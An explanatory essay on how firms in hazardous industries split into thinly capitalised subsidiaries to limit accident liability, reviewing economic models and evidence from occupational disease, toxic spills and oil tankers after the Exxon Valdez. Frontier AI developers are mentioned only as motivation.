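# Dividing companies to limit liability in hazardous industries, and what it implies for frontier AI

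## How dividing a company limits what victims can collect

When a company causes an accident, the people it harms can collect compensation only from its assets and insurance. A business can therefore reduce its potential losses by placing dangerous work in a separate company that owns little. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not fully pay the damages a court might award against it. Asset partitioning is the wider practice of dividing property among legally separate companies so that creditors of one cannot claim the property of another.

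Taxi fleets, tobacco manufacturers, waste handlers and oil shippers have all used some form of corporate division to limit liability, and economists have studied its effect on safety since the 1980s. The practice now also matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because an accident involving such a model could cost far more than a small subsidiary owns.

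### Limited liability

The practice relies on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. In the United States, the rule has covered accident claims for more than a century. Someone who pays $1,000 for shares in a chemical company may lose that money after a toxic leak, but the victims cannot claim the person's house.

Limited liability also protects a company that owns another company. Suppose a manufacturer with $10 billion in assets sets up a subsidiary, gives it $100 million and has it run a hazardous plant. If the plant causes $1 billion of harm, the manufacturer loses its $100 million and the victims go without the other $900 million. The exception is veil piercing, where a court makes the owners pay the company's debts.

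In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the usual justifications for limited liability do not hold for accident claims. One justification is that individuals cannot easily bear very large risks. A parent company usually can, because it is often large compared with the damages its subsidiary might owe, it owns other businesses with unrelated risks, and its shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

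They did not object to limited liability towards lenders. A bank can read a company's accounts before it lends. If the company owns little, the bank can charge more interest, refuse the loan, or ask the owners for a guarantee. LoPucki pointed out in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that banks routinely ask the owners of small companies for guarantees. Those owners therefore have limited liability towards people their company injures, but not towards their bank. Separate subsidiaries can also make lending cheaper, because a lender need only investigate the business it is lending to. The existence of subsidiaries is therefore weak evidence that a group is avoiding accident claims.

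A neighbour of the plant or a pedestrian hit by a taxi has no such opportunity. The owners alone decide how much property to expose to accident claims, and the prices they pay for credit and supplies need not reflect the harm they leave uncovered. Employees and customers fall between the bank and the pedestrian. For these groups, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed asking whether people in that position could have understood the risk beforehand and declined it.

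### Ways to keep assets out of reach

The simplest method is to create a subsidiary. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how owners of large New York taxi fleets split them into companies that each held two or three medallions, the licences that allow a cab to operate. A medallion was worth about $275,000 in the 1990s. The victim of a crash could have claimed against $27.5 million of property if one company had owned a hundred medallions, but could collect at most $550,000 plus a minimal insurance policy from a company that owned two. The tobacco company Philip Morris created a holding company and said openly that the purpose was to insulate each business from the liabilities of the others.

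A spin-off separates the businesses more completely. The parent turns the hazardous business into an independent company and distributes the shares to its own shareholders, or sells them. The parent gives up control and future profits, and in return it no longer owns the company that might cause an accident. Shareholders who receive the new shares still own both businesses, but someone with a claim against one company cannot collect from the other's assets.

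A company can also hire an outside contractor to do its dangerous work. Hansmann and Kraakman describe how this might look in pharmaceuticals. Small firms would develop and first sell new drugs, and a large manufacturer would buy a product line only once it had proved safe. Claims over unsafe drugs would then fall on small firms with little money to pay them. But the buyer may lose economies of scale by contracting out, and Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found in a model of the oil industry that a judgment-proof contractor's poor care can create liability costs that outweigh the saving.

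An operating company can lease its plant and other valuable equipment from an affiliate (a company under the same ownership, for instance), so that it owns little for accident victims to seize. A mortgage has a similar effect, because a secured lender collects before victims do. Che and Spier illustrate the size of this effect with a small example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion that will bring in $200 of cash, with a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm.

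- If the lender ranks ahead of the victims, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get $200. Their expected recovery is $20.
- If the victims rank ahead of the lender, they get the medallion and the cash, $500 in all. Their expected recovery is $50.

The secured loan makes the entrepreneur $30 better off in expectation, which is the amount the victims lose. At this level of borrowing, it also leads the entrepreneur to take more care. A lender who ranks behind the victims charges about 11% interest to cover the risk, which cuts what the entrepreneur has left to lose from $200 to $167. A precaution that costs $18 and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% is worth taking to protect $200 but not $167. However, if the entrepreneur also borrows against the $200 of future cash and spends the money, the company has nothing left for victims, and the entrepreneur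 has no financial reason to take the precaution.

Large companies can do something similar by borrowing against their plants and paying the loan out as dividends, or by distributing profits as they earn them. This matters most when harm takes years to appear. *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) models owners who take profits out of a hazardous business and close it before the damage comes to light, as happened at many abandoned waste sites. When Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, state laws commonly kept shareholders liable for three to five years after a company dissolved, and many hazards stay hidden for longer than that. Courts can undo a transfer as fraudulent if the debtor made it to defeat creditors, or if it left the debtor insolvent without fair value in return. That is a poor remedy for dividends that a solvent company paid long before anyone knew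 of a hazard. Early liquidation may still be rare among large companies. The legal scholar Mark Roe thought so, because of how managers run modern corporations.

### The judgment-proof problem

These arrangements also affect how careful the company is. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard account. A person with $30,000 who causes an accident that does $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid it than an accident that does $30,000 of harm.

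In Shavell's model, an injurer takes care that costs *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *D*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)D*. Strict liability means liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Under this rule, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets *A* smaller than *D* minimizes *x + p(x)A* instead, and so takes less care. An injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

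Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, derived the corresponding condition for a company that acts for its shareholders. Let *q* be the rate at which accidents occur and *s(q)* the safety spending needed to hold the rate there, so that *−s′(q)* is the cost of lowering the rate a little further. A fully capitalized firm, one worth at least as much as the worst accident it could cause, chooses the level of safety at which

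*−s′(q) = average harm per accident.*

The last dollar it spends on safety saves a dollar of expected harm, which is also the best outcome for society. A firm worth less than the worst accident stops sooner, where

*−s′(q) = average loss to the owners per accident.*

The owners lose the smaller of the harm and the firm's market value. Market value includes expected future profits, so the owners of a very profitable subsidiary can lose more than the value of its equipment, and the subsidiary will therefore spend more on safety.

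#### Example: a $5 million precaution

A plant has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Spending $5 million would cut the chance to 1%. The plant could belong to a company that can pay the full $1 billion, or to a subsidiary with $100 million in assets and no insurance.

| | Company that can pay in full | Subsidiary with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability at 2% | $20 million | $2 million |
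| Expected liability at 1% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $10 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $5 million | $5 million |

The company that can pay victims in full buys the precaution, but the subsidiary does not, because it has less than $500 million of its own to lose.

A parent might prefer to use the subsidiary because doing so saves it an expected $13 million. If the parent ran the plant itself, it would spend $5 million on the precaution and expect to pay $10 million in damages, for a total of $15 million. Through the subsidiary, it spends nothing on the precaution and expects to lose $2 million. Meanwhile, the victims' expected uncompensated loss rises from zero to $18 million. That is $5 million more than the parent saves, a net loss from skipping a precaution that would have prevented more harm than it cost.

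The parent may also run plants that should not operate. If this plant earns $10 million before safety and accident costs, a company facing $15 million of those costs would close it. The subsidiary would expect to pay only $2 million, so it would keep the plant open and expect to make $8 million. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

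The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Proper care then removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. With the numbers above, a negligent company faces a 2% chance of losing everything it has. Spending $5 million on proper care removes that risk, which is worthwhile if the company has more than $250 million at stake, half the figure under strict liability. A subsidiary with $100 million would still not spend the money, because its expected loss is only $2 million.

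Insurance could close the gap, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear. A company may also be unable to buy enough cover. An underwriter told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that, outside specialty markets, no corporation could buy more than $400 million to $500 million of liability insurance.

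### Can a judgment-proof company be too careful?

Shavell's model assumes that taking care does not reduce the money available for damages. This is reasonable for a driver who pays attention to the road, but less so for a factory that buys safety equipment. Shavell mentioned the point in a note but considered it unimportant. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that when care costs money, a company at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much.

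Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain the reasoning plainly. If an accident would take everything the company has, a dollar spent on care is a dollar the company would have lost anyway in the event of an accident. The dollar really costs the company something only if there is no accident, so its expected cost is *1 − p* dollars. In effect, victims subsidize the precaution. Society's best level of care satisfies *−p′(x)D = 1*, while the company chooses the level at which

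*−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x).*

Both sides are smaller in the company's condition than in society's. The company has less to lose than the harm it would do, which reduces the left side and discourages care, while the subsidy reduces the right side and encourages care.

The subsidy can lead a company to take more care than is best for society only in a narrow range of cases. Combining the two conditions shows that the company's assets, after paying for the best level of care, must exceed *(1 − p)D*. For a $1 billion accident, that means more than $990 million if the probability is 1%, or more than $700 million if it is 30%. Beard's result therefore matters for companies that have frequent accidents or could pay for nearly all the damage. The subsidy makes almost no difference to the subsidiary with $100 million, because the precaution still leaves it $3.95 million worse off, compared with $4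 million without the subsidy.

Van ’t Veld and colleagues also object to the argument itself. For the subsidy to work, the company must hold spare cash that it would lose in an accident. Directors acting for shareholders would pay that cash out as dividends straight away, and every dollar spent on safety would then leave shareholders with a full dollar less. The subsidy also depends on how far ahead the company commits its safety budget. A shorter period means a smaller chance of an accident within it, so the subsidy shrinks, falling towards zero if managers can adjust spending continuously.

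This reply is convincing for a subsidiary whose parent deliberately keeps it short of cash, but less so for an ordinary business that holds back money for wages and repairs, or whose lenders restrict its dividends. As van 't Veld and colleagues acknowledge, their model covers only companies without debt, and a company could also take excessive care if it buys safety equipment on credit at a price that doesn't depend on how careful it is.

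Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) argue in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that Beard's subsidy can lead to excess spending only on precautions that make an accident less likely, not on those that only limit the damage, such as lifeboats. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If it drops a damage-limiting precaution and the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24. The company's expected liability stays at 10, because it would lose everything in either case. It has no financial reason to buy such a precaution unless doing so can bring the harm down to an amount the company could pay. A very small subsidiary in a very dangerous business might therefore spend something on preventing accidents and nothing on containing them.

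### Being poor and choosing to be poor

Shavell took the injurer's assets as given. Some firms are poor without having planned to be, but the taxi owner with a hundred medallions in fifty companies is not poor, and neither is the manufacturer with $10 billion. Che and Spier call deliberate steps to shield assets from future victims "strategic judgment proofing."

A poor independent operator and a thinly funded subsidiary may leave the same damages unpaid, but the difference between them affects what a government can sensibly do. Shavell considered a rule that firms must own a minimum amount before they may operate. His example was a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but, because accidents are unlikely, has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out some small operators who could afford the $100,000 and might have been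 reasonably careful. That is a real drawback when the operators are poor, but it matters much less when the operator is the subsidiary of a wealthy parent that can supply the money and has chosen not to.

It is harder to establish how many companies make this choice. LoPucki expected nearly all of them to do so eventually, because they could profit without putting assets at risk, and computers had made it inexpensive to keep the records that a divided business needs. He conceded that the largest businesses had mostly held back, which he attributed to expense, public relations and social norms. Another legal scholar, James J. White, replied that the data showed no growth in judgment-proofing. Schwarcz took up this objection in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*.

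Whether a parent gains from dividing depends on what it costs to run a separate company. A parent that would save $13 million by dividing will do it if duplicated management and lost economies of scale cost $3 million a year, but not if they cost $20 million. Where dividing is cheap, stricter liability should favour small firms with little to lose, and such firms should become common in hazardous industries.

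## Small firms in hazardous US industries, 1967 to 1980

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested that prediction in a widely cited paper, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied where small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, while employers' liability was expanding for illnesses that appear years after workers handle toxic materials. They concluded that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the country by roughly 20%.

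### Diseases that take years to appear

A worker who loses a finger in a machine can claim at once, while the employer is still in business, but one who breathes in a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades and cannot claim until the disease appears. In the meantime, the owners can take out the profits and close the company, as in Mason and Swanson's model of early liquidation. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that the delay gives a business many ways to avoid paying, and that the size of the eventual claims gives it a strong reason to use them.

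Asbestos is the extreme case. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2011) cites estimates that asbestos litigation has targeted more than 8,400 companies, bankrupted at least 85 of them, and will cost defendants a total of $200 billion to $265 billion.

A large manufacturer that wants to avoid claims from one workshop can stop doing the dangerous work itself more easily than it can close the whole company. A maker of plastic parts, for example, might shut the workshop where its employees mix a toxic resin and buy the mixed resin from a small supplier. Anyone who later develops cancer from mixing the resin would then be a former employee of the supplier, which may have few assets or may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins called this vertical divestiture, because the company gives up one stage in a chain of production.

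US employers had long paid for work-related illness through workers' compensation, which covers medical costs and part of a worker's lost wages whether or not the employer was careless. In exchange, workers normally cannot sue their employer for negligence. Gormley and Matsa describe two exceptions that can be very expensive for employers. Workers can sue an employer that also produced the harmful substance, or one that knew about the danger and took few precautions, and can claim punitive damages and damages for pain and suffering. In a 2002 reprint of their paper, Ringleb and Wiggins say that liability rules changed in the early 1970s in a way that made divestiture attractive.

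*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a well-known case. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back to it. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. In 1975, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plant should be demolished and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

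The arrangement did not keep Allied out of legal trouble, because Allied itself was illegally discharging Kepone into the James River. It is also unclear why Allied hired the contractor. A company may subcontract a product because a specialist can make it more cheaply, and the contractor's lack of assets may matter only afterwards.

### What the entry figures show

Ringleb and Wiggins used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with another, to relate small firms' entry into many industries to the hazards of each. According to the summary in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998), small manufacturing companies entered in especially large numbers where workers' exposure to toxic substances created a high potential liability for long-term disease. Comparing sectors is useful because a general boom in small business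 would have raised entry in safe industries too.

Ringleb and Wiggins measured the entry of new firms, and inferred that large companies had closed their hazardous processes and contracted them out. A new firm in a dangerous industry might have taken over work from a large manufacturer, but it might equally have started up on its own to compete with one, and the number of new firms would be the same in both cases. The 2002 reprint concludes only that the figures suggest divestiture may be a significant problem.

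The 20% estimate also warrants caution. It is based on the number of companies, which can rise a great deal even when little work has moved. If ten small workshops take over one stage of production from a factory, there are ten more small firms, but the factory still does most of the work. The estimate also covers small corporations across the whole economy, including many shops and offices where nobody handles carcinogens. If hazardous industries contained a quarter of all small corporations, for instance, the number in those industries would have had to rise by 80% to produce a 20% increase overall.

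The federal government began to regulate workplace safety in the early 1970s, so liability was not the only thing that changed in these years. If inspectors paid more attention to large plants than to small ones, regulation would also have moved dangerous work towards small firms in the same industries.

Evidence on how companies organize their own work bears more directly on the inference. A vertically integrated company carries out several successive stages of production itself instead of buying parts or materials from others. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* (Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, 1992) found that companies were less likely to be vertically integrated when they faced legal claims over employees' exposure to hazardous materials. Small firms' production also increased in the industries concerned. One would expect both results if large companies were handing dangerous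 stages over to suppliers. However, Ringleb worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

The economist James Rebitzer found something similar in the petrochemical industry. Brooks, in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, describes how the rules on employer liability encouraged large petrochemical companies to leave the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors, even though the large companies were often better placed to do both. The attempt to avoid liability may therefore have made the work more dangerous, even if the contractors had enough money to pay claims.

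Brooks thought all of these studies described one special case, and he found in his own work on oil shipping that large companies were moving in the opposite direction.

### Could small firms win without any divestiture?

van ’t Veld and colleagues offer an explanation in which no large company has to give anything up. In their model, liability puts large firms at a disadvantage, and small firms take over the industry by competing with them.

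Suppose that every plant costs the same to build and has the same chance of an accident, and that each firm owns *k* plants. An accident at any plant can cost the firm everything it owns, which includes its other plants. If *v* is the market value per plant, the firm is worth *kv*. With *q* again standing for the accident rate, the owners' expected loss for each plant is

*q × (average of the smaller of the harm and kv).*

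Shareholders' expected loss per plant rises with the number of plants the firm owns, until the firm is worth as much as the worst accident would cost. Shareholders in a larger firm therefore need higher earnings from each plant before they will invest. A small firm can charge less and still satisfy its investors, because bankruptcy would spare them more of the cost of an accident.

Large firms can overcome this disadvantage if they are sufficiently better at preventing accidents. In a numerical example, each plant is worth $10 million and has a 5% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of harm. A safety programme that costs $3 million a year would reduce that chance to 0.1%. One firm owns a single plant and another owns ten, and neither has insurance. The table gives each firm's yearly safety spending plus expected liability, per plant.

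| | Firm with one plant | Firm with ten plants |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant needs its own programme | $0.5 million, without the programme | $3.1 million, with the programme |
| One programme covers all ten plants | $0.5 million, without the programme | $0.4 million, with the programme |

The firm with one plant never buys the programme. It can lose only $10 million in an accident, so the programme would save it $490,000 a year and cost $3 million. The firm with ten plants buys the programme in both cases, because it could lose $100 million in an accident and the programme saves it $4.9 million a year at each plant.

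If every plant needs its own programme, the small firm can undercut the large one by $2.6 million a year for each plant. The industry then ends up with small firms that take no precautions, and the expected harm is $5 million a year per plant, the same as with no liability at all. Victims bear $4.5 million of that. If large firms also produced more cheaply, society would lose those savings too. In the second case, the ten-plant firm spreads the cost of the programme, undercuts its small rivals and operates safely.

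van ’t Veld and colleagues accordingly make the effect of liability depend on economies of scale in accident prevention, meaning how much cheaper safety becomes as a firm grows. They identify a condition on these economies under which imposing liability is certain to leave society better off. If the condition fails, they warn, imposing liability may be a gamble with high stakes. They also show that if size gives no advantage in either production or safety, liability always favours small firms.

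Their model fits the entry figures as well as divestiture does, and they cite such studies as consistent with it. The finding on vertical integration is some evidence for divestiture, but it is not conclusive. If small firms can do a dangerous stage of production more cheaply because they will never pay for the harm, large manufacturers may buy from them simply for the low price.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. A government could discourage divestiture by making manufacturers pay for harm that their contractors cause, but this would not affect small firms that compete with the manufacturers and have no contract with them. Requiring small firms to hold insurance or post a bond would cover both contractors and competitors.

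### Spills under state clean-up laws

If stricter liability generally increases the number of small firms, it should also have done so when US states tightened their pollution laws. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst hazardous waste sites. States passed similar laws for sites that the federal programme does not cover, but some held companies liable only for negligence. According to Alberini and Austin, 27 states had strict liability in 1987 and 40 by 1995. They compared toxic spills in states with and without it over those years, using reports to the EPA from companies and others.

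Their first results, in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, differed by chemical. Strict liability made no detectable difference to the number of spills of halogenated solvents, a family of industrial cleaning chemicals. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate number of spills in states with strict liability. Those states also tended to have more manufacturers, including more small ones.

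States with strict liability had more spills both before and after they adopted it. States with many serious spills have more reason to pass a strict law, so the higher count doesn't show that the laws failed. When Alberini and Austin allowed for this in their 1999 paper, strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills. They still thought that companies were passing risky work to small firms that liability could not fully reach, and wrote that this seemed to be widespread.

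They later became more doubtful. In the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they reported that strict liability reduced both the frequency and severity of releases, with effects that varied by firm size. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but the states' laws had not necessarily increased their number.

This is evidence against treating the 20% estimate as a general rule about liability. It is weaker evidence against divestiture, because a large company can transfer a dangerous process to an existing small firm. That makes the small firm riskier without changing the number of firms, which is close to what Alberini and Austin describe. Small firms might also have more spills simply because they have less to lose and take less care.

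The spill reports could not distinguish between these possibilities because most did not identify the company responsible. Alberini and Austin therefore had to compare the total number of spills in each state with its mix of large and small manufacturers. A state-level link between small firms and spills does not establish that the small firms caused the spills.

The two settings also differ in ways that would make entry less likely under the state laws. Companies already faced strict liability under the federal law for the worst sites, so a state law added less to what they could lose. The spills in the study were sudden releases, which people usually notice quickly. Owners have much less time to empty or close a company after a chlorine leak than after exposing workers to a carcinogen. But a company can avoid most of a penalty even without a long delay. Alberini and Austin mention Kim-Stan,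 a Virginia landfill that came to officials' attention after a fish kill in 1989. The state fined it $1.5 million, and it filed for bankruptcy and paid $100,000.

### Companies that grew instead

Like Ringleb and Wiggins, Gormley and Matsa studied liability for occupational disease, but they followed individual companies. They looked at what happened when scientists discovered that a chemical already in use was a carcinogen. Such a discovery raises the chance of large future claims but does not immediately change a company's sales or costs. The 121 such discoveries between 1980 and 2006 affected 2,209 companies in more than 100 industries. Before each discovery, the affected companies closely resembled unaffected ones in size, growth and debt.

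Within a few years of a discovery, companies that had used the chemical were on average about 10% larger than companies that had not, and they had paid for most of the growth with shareholders' money instead of loans. If they had responded to liability by keeping property away from future victims, they should have become smaller or more indebted. At least half of the growth came from buying other businesses, which tended to be large and to generate plenty of cash. Many were in unrelated fields.

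Financially weak companies accounted for most of the growth. Those at high risk of bankruptcy grew by 38% to 48% more than similar companies without the new liability, while those at low risk did not grow on average. The weak companies therefore acquired more assets that victims could claim. The judgment-proof problem would suggest the reverse, because a weak company has the least to lose from an accident.

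Managers' own interests help explain why the affected companies bought profitable businesses unrelated to the chemical. Such a purchase makes a company more likely to survive a wave of claims. A shareholder with a varied portfolio can tolerate the failure of one company, but its chief executive would lose a job and perhaps much of their wealth. Shareholders seem to have disliked these purchases. The affected companies paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than other buyers did, and their share prices responded 1.3 percentage points worse to the announcements on average. Chief executives who substantially expanded their companies were less likely to lose their jobs later.

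Total assets grew by almost 35% at companies where outside investors had little power over management. Companies where outside investors had more power, or where managers owned few shares, did not grow and paid out more money to shareholders. Gormley and Matsa suggest that shareholders wanted this, partly because money that has left a company is no longer available for damages. So although the average company made itself better able to pay victims, some of the best-governed companies made themselves less able to.

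Published court opinions suggest that subsidiaries would often have protected companies from liability, although Gormley and Matsa doubt that they could have, because courts can pierce the veil. LoPucki cites a study by the law professor Robert Thompson of 1,583 published opinions on veil piercing. In accident and injury cases that involved corporate groups, courts made the parent or an affiliate pay about 26% of the time. Published opinions are not a random sample of disputes, however.

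A better explanation for why these companies might not have divided themselves is that their workers had already been exposed to the chemical when scientists discovered the danger. Moving production to a contractor would have reduced later exposure but not removed claims over past exposure, and a court might have undone an attempt to move the company's assets. Ringleb and Wiggins were concerned with companies that expected claims and moved the work beforehand. Gormley and Matsa studied publicly traded companies, so their results cannot show whether small private firms were entering the same industries.

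### How common is the practice?

Managers' desire to keep their jobs also features in the wider argument about corporate judgment-proofing. LoPucki expected the practice to spread, so he had to explain why so few of the largest companies were judgment-proof when they went bankrupt. One of his explanations was that a company can escape large claims only by going through bankruptcy, and its managers rarely keep their jobs when it does. In the reorganizations of large public companies he studied with William Whitford, 95% of the chief executives in office when the business failed had left by the time the court approved a plan. LoPucki thought shareholders would eventually overcome managers' resistance by paying them more to accept the risk.

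Some critics doubted that shareholders had anything to gain, since they usually lose their investment too when a company goes bankrupt to avoid paying damages. LoPucki replied with an example of a project that costs $40 and produces $100, with an even chance of also causing $130 of harm (the dollar units are added here). Society loses $5 on average. The investors can lose only their $40, so they expect to gain $10. If $30 of the money comes from lenders who are repaid before accident victims, the investors and lenders together expect to gain $25. The promoters can collect that gain by selling the project before anyone knows whether there will be an accident.

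For most large companies, however, the possible saving was modest. In a survey that LoPucki used, 729 fairly large US and Canadian companies spent an average of 0.255% of their revenue on liability insurance and uninsured claims, or about $5 million a year for a typical company with revenue of nearly $2 billion. Liability premiums were about eight times as large a share of revenue at companies with sales of $100 million as at those with $5 billion, and they varied even more between industries. Judgment-proofing should therefore be most common in a limited number of risky industries, which is where Ringleb and Wiggins found the small firms.

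White, in *Corporate judgment proofing*, called LoPucki's story fictional. His evidence came from the published accounts of almost all American public companies. If companies were putting their property out of reach, he reasoned, their accounts should reveal more secured debt, fewer assets relative to what they owed, and less liability insurance. Schwarcz summarizes what he found:

- Secured debt had not grown as a share of companies' assets, and fewer companies had a significant amount of it.
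- The median company's assets stayed close to 1.75 times its liabilities.
- Companies' liability insurance did not change significantly between 1981 and 1995.

These figures are good evidence against a general move towards judgment-proofing among public companies. They are much weaker evidence about particular industries, because a median for the whole economy would hardly change if only waste handlers or chemical makers divided themselves. White also left out private companies, reasoning that few could cause enough harm to matter. White similarly argued that only a company with substantial assets can cause enormous damage, but Schwarcz pointed out that a company that leases its equipment can do just as much harm as one that owns it.

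A more basic difficulty is that public companies publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent and its subsidiaries as if they were one business. White tried to get around this by examining 22 companies in risky lines of work, and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries. But the number of subsidiaries does not indicate how much money each one has. He also gave examples of prominent companies that had paid for their subsidiaries' accidents, including Union Carbide after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. LoPucki, however, had evidence that the legal divisions within a group could affect how much creditors received. Among the 43 largest bankruptcy reorganizations of the 1980s, he and Whitford found nine, about a fifth, in which unsecured creditors recovered substantially different shares of their money depending on which company in the group owed it.

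Schwarcz agreed with White that judgment-proofing would not become widespread, but for different reasons. He first considered deals between unrelated companies. LoPucki had imagined an oil company that sold everything it owned, leased it back and carried on as before. Schwarcz observed that victims could still collect from the cash the company received, until it paid that cash out to shareholders. A company that sold $10 million of property might also owe as much as $3.5 million in tax, at the 35% federal rate then in force. The buyer would want a share of the benefit, and both companies would risk bad publicity and legal trouble. Schwarcz concluded that unrelated companies would seldom find such a deal worthwhile.

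Schwarcz's argument is less persuasive for a parent and its own subsidiary, because no outsider has to agree to the arrangement or receive a share of the gain. He accepted that companies under common control were more likely to try it, but thought that existing law, including veil piercing and the rules on fraudulent transfers, made the costs outweigh the benefits. He acknowledged that theory alone could not predict how far the practice would spread among related companies, and for that he relied on White's figures. But those figures come from consolidated accounts, in which a manufacturer that moved a dangerous plant into a subsidiary with $100 million would report much the same assets and debts as before.

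## Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill

Public agencies and insurers record who owns and operates each tanker, so it is easier to see how owners divide their property from these records than from company accounts. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress and most coastal states then greatly increased what a shipowner could owe for a spill. Many people in the industry expected careful carriers to leave American waters to companies that each owned a single, poorly maintained ship. Some owners did divide their fleets, but the large oil companies came to carry a larger share of the crude shipped between US ports.

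### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

An American law of 1851 limited a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship and its cargo after the accident, which might be very little if the ship had sunk. By the 1980s, tanker owners were strictly liable for spills, but only up to $150 per ton of the ship's size. *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* (Price, 1991) also mentions an overall cap of $14 million.

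The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the liability limit to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume), with a minimum of $10 million for tankers over 3,000 tons. It also required owners to replace single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones over the following decades. The new limit was still low compared with the cost of a disaster. *On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport* (Jin and Kite-Powell, 1999) estimates that it would have been about $129 million for the Exxon Valdez. Exxon's environmental restoration agreement with the state and federal governments cost about $2 billion, and it paid over $300 million more to settle private claims.

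However, an owner can easily lose the limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, it does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. The breach can be the owner's, an employee's or a contractor's. An owner also loses the limit by failing to report a spill or refusing to cooperate with the clean-up. In 2006, Congress raised the basic figures to $3,000 per ton for single-hulled tankers and $1,900 per ton for others.

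The Act also let states impose their own liability. In *Liability and organizational choice*, Brooks reports that 20 of 23 coastal states set no limit on that liability. Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, counted six of 24 states with a limit. On either count, an owner who sent a tanker to the United States had to assume that a bad spill could lead to unlimited claims.

Owners could still limit their losses by dividing their fleets among separate companies, as New York's taxi owners did. If each tanker belongs to its own company, victims of a spill can claim only against that ship, which may have sunk, and any insurance the company holds.

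### Single-ship companies

Intertanko warned Congress in 1989 that unlimited liability would shift the trade from large, responsible firms to single-ship companies with few assets. When President Bush signed the Act, he expressed concern that smaller companies, less able to pay for a clean-up, would replace the major oil companies.

Several large carriers seemed to be withdrawing their ships from the U.S. oil trade. Royal Dutch/Shell and the French oil company Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. A.P. Moeller, a Danish company with one of the world's largest independent tanker fleets, soon did the same. Price also lists the tanker company Teekay and the Belgian oil company Petrofina, and notes that these companies made an exception for an offshore terminal in Louisiana.

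Other companies looked for ways to stay in the trade with less at risk. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that some owners prepared to divide their fleets into single-ship companies. A single-ship company could still lose an expensive ocean-going tanker, so by mid-1991 some large shippers were stopping outside US waters and transferring their oil to small "ferry" ships.

Companies also tried to avoid owning the oil. The federal Act does not make the owner of the cargo liable, but some states do. At least one international oil company transferred title to oil at sea to a company in Switzerland, and refiners began to refuse ownership until the oil reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own it in the meantime for a fee starting at 10 cents a barrel, or $100,000 for a million-barrel cargo. But in a New York case, a court held that a broker could be strictly liable for a spill of oil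 it neither owned nor delivered, because it had chosen the method of delivery.

The best-known figures on divided fleets come from Ketkar (1995), in *Protection of marine resources*. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers that traded in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite the increase as part of the response to the Act, but most of the period came before the Act, and the two figures don't show when the share rose. If it had risen steadily from 1980, it would have reached about 44% in 1990, leaving less than two percentage points for the Act to explain. If it had stayed level until the Exxon Valdez ran aground, the new laws could account for nearly all of the 16-point rise.

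Much of the rise probably came earlier. Nearly a third of the tankers already belonged to single-ship companies in 1980, when the federal limit was still low. Oil companies had also been selling tankers for years, and refiners' share of tanker tonnage fell from about 35% in 1972 to 15% in 1993. Any sale by an oil company to a single-ship company increases the share of tankers in single-ship companies, whatever the reason for the sale. Some owners may also have set up single-ship companies to make borrowing cheaper.

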